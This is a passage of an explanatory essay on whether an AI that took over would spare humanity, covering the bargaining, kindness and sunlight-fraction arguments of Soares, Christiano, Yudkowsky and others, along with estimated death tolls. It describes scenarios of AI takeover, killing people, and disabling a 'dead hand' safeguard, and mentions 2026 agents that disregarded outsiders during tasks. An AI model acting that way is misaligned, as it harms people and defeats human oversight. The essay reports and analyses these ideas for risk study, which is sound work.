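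Grace (2023), in a post for AI Impacts, disagreed with this view of ants, arguing that they could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, and checking foundations for rot. Grace estimated that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, paid in sugar. The reason people don't hire ants is that they can't tell them what they want or promise to pay them, and an ant may be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes.

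People can't bargain with ants because they can't talk to them, but AI systems can talk to people. Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If people could promise ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

Grace concedes that the comparison with ants is worse for people in another respect, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. But that may not happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, and people might keep some niche uses for a while.

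Soares replied in *But why would the AI kill us?* that being useful to an AI wouldn't be enough to keep people alive. He argued that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment. People keep cows because they can't yet turn the same materials into something they like better. Horses have survived the arrival of cars largely because some people enjoy having them around.

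Soares's reply is convincing about hiring people to work. Hiring a person means leaving them the food, land and energy they live on, so the AI would compare their work with what it could make from those resources. The reply is less convincing about getting people to move out of the AI's way, since moving takes no skill. If evicting them by force would use any resources, the AI could gain by offering them slightly less than that amount to leave. But this is the bargaining model again, and the offer shrinks as eviction takes fewer resources.

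### Could a little kindness be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Soares's post that a powerful AI might spare people even if it had nothing to gain from them. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth fit to live on might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which is trivial to an AI that plans to spread through space.

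Sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a faint preference would decide whether it did so. Human societies spend more than a trillionth of their income, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many things that most people barely care about, such as preserving the environment or honouring gods that they doubt exist. Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up with some slight concern for the civilisation that built it, because preferences form in messy ways. He also points out that an AI that slightly disliked people could kill them using just as few resources.

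Christiano thought an AI takeover was about 50% likely to kill billions of people, mostly for reasons other than indifference. A fairly weak AI might kill many people in order to take over. Rival AI systems might also strip Earth of resources to get ahead of one another. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to a single ruler, but it could make one of several competitors lose most of its share.

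Until an AI can work in space, Earth holds nearly all the resources it can reach. Earth becomes a tiny part of those resources only afterward, so the kindness argument is strongest after the most dangerous period has ended.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, draws a similar distinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt expects a takeover by misaligned AI systems to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction is unlikely, and calls the whole topic very speculative. One commenter on Soares's post was more pessimistic, estimating a 50% chance that such a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these imply a one in three chance of extinction, though the commenter later said both outcomes were notably less likely than those estimates.

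In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answered a simpler version of the argument, that people are safe because the solar system is so large. To let sunlight reach Earth, an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap and give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output, less than one part in two billion. The same fraction of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because you ask, since being able to afford it easily doesn't make him want to.

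Readers pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, around $100 million by one reader's count. Others objected that people would only be asking an AI to let them keep what they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky had said that he meant the comparison narrowly, and it does refute the idea that a large surplus is enough by itself. But as another reader complained, it doesn't answer Christiano's argument, because Christiano relies on the surplus only to show how little kindness an AI would need.

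Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### What each side assumes about the AI's values

Suppose an AI could use the sun's full output, and each part of that output were equally useful to it. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the output, so the AI would leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth if it valued people's survival at more than that fraction of the full output's value. This threshold is very low, but an AI with no concern for people at all would not meet it.

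Christiano assumes that training will leave most AI systems with a mixture of preferences, and that it would be surprising if none of them gave people even this much weight. Soares assumes that concern for people won't appear unless developers put it there, and that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, would be almost as hard as giving it the right goals in full. Yudkowsky adds that companies will keep building AI systems that pursue their goals relentlessly, because systems that don't would be less useful and less profitable.

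They also disagree about what an AI with slight concern would care about. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. But it might then build its own improved version of humans and let the originals die, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that no animal suffered. The Bit Universe raised the same problem, since an agent that cared about a region could still remake it completely. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay worried that an AI with slight concern might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

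The behaviour of current models is only weak evidence of how a powerful AI would treat people. In the incidents of 2026, some agents gave little or no weight to outsiders while trying to finish a task. The kindness argument is about what an AI does with resources it barely needs, which researchers haven't tested. A test of whether agents return surplus computing time could also let them use it to help a stranger.

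### What would favour restraint

The original example shows how much difference each kind of protection could make. In the rows about concern, the AI gives a gain or loss to people half the weight of its own.

| Situation | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.15 |
| Fighting costs the AI 0.3 instead of 0.05 | 0.40 |
| The AI has some concern for people | 0.30 |
| The AI has some concern, is certain to win, and can fight at no cost to itself | 0.10 |

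The losses an AI would suffer in a conflict with people give it the most reason to bargain while it still depends on human industry. People could keep those losses high by limiting how many essential jobs they hand over to machines. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems to many different designs to make it harder for them to act together.

Salib and Goldstein mention a more drastic option in a footnote, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy things an AI wanted if the AI took over. This would give the AI less to gain from a takeover, but the system could also go off by mistake, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it before trying to take over.

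Promises are easier to believe when neither side expects to be much stronger next year. In the ten-year example, people attacked only because of the upgrade. If the AI's chance of winning had stayed at one half, breaking the agreement after a year would have given it an expected 0.5 × 9 − 0.05 = 4.45 units. The even split would have given it 4.5, so it would have kept the agreement. A limit on upgrades would make promises believable in this way only if both sides could check it and every developer, including those in rival countries, followed it.

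In the last row of the table, the hardest case, the AI has nothing to fear from people, but they still keep something. If the AI had half as much concern for people, the most they could keep would fall from 0.10 to about 0.03, and with no concern it would fall to zero.
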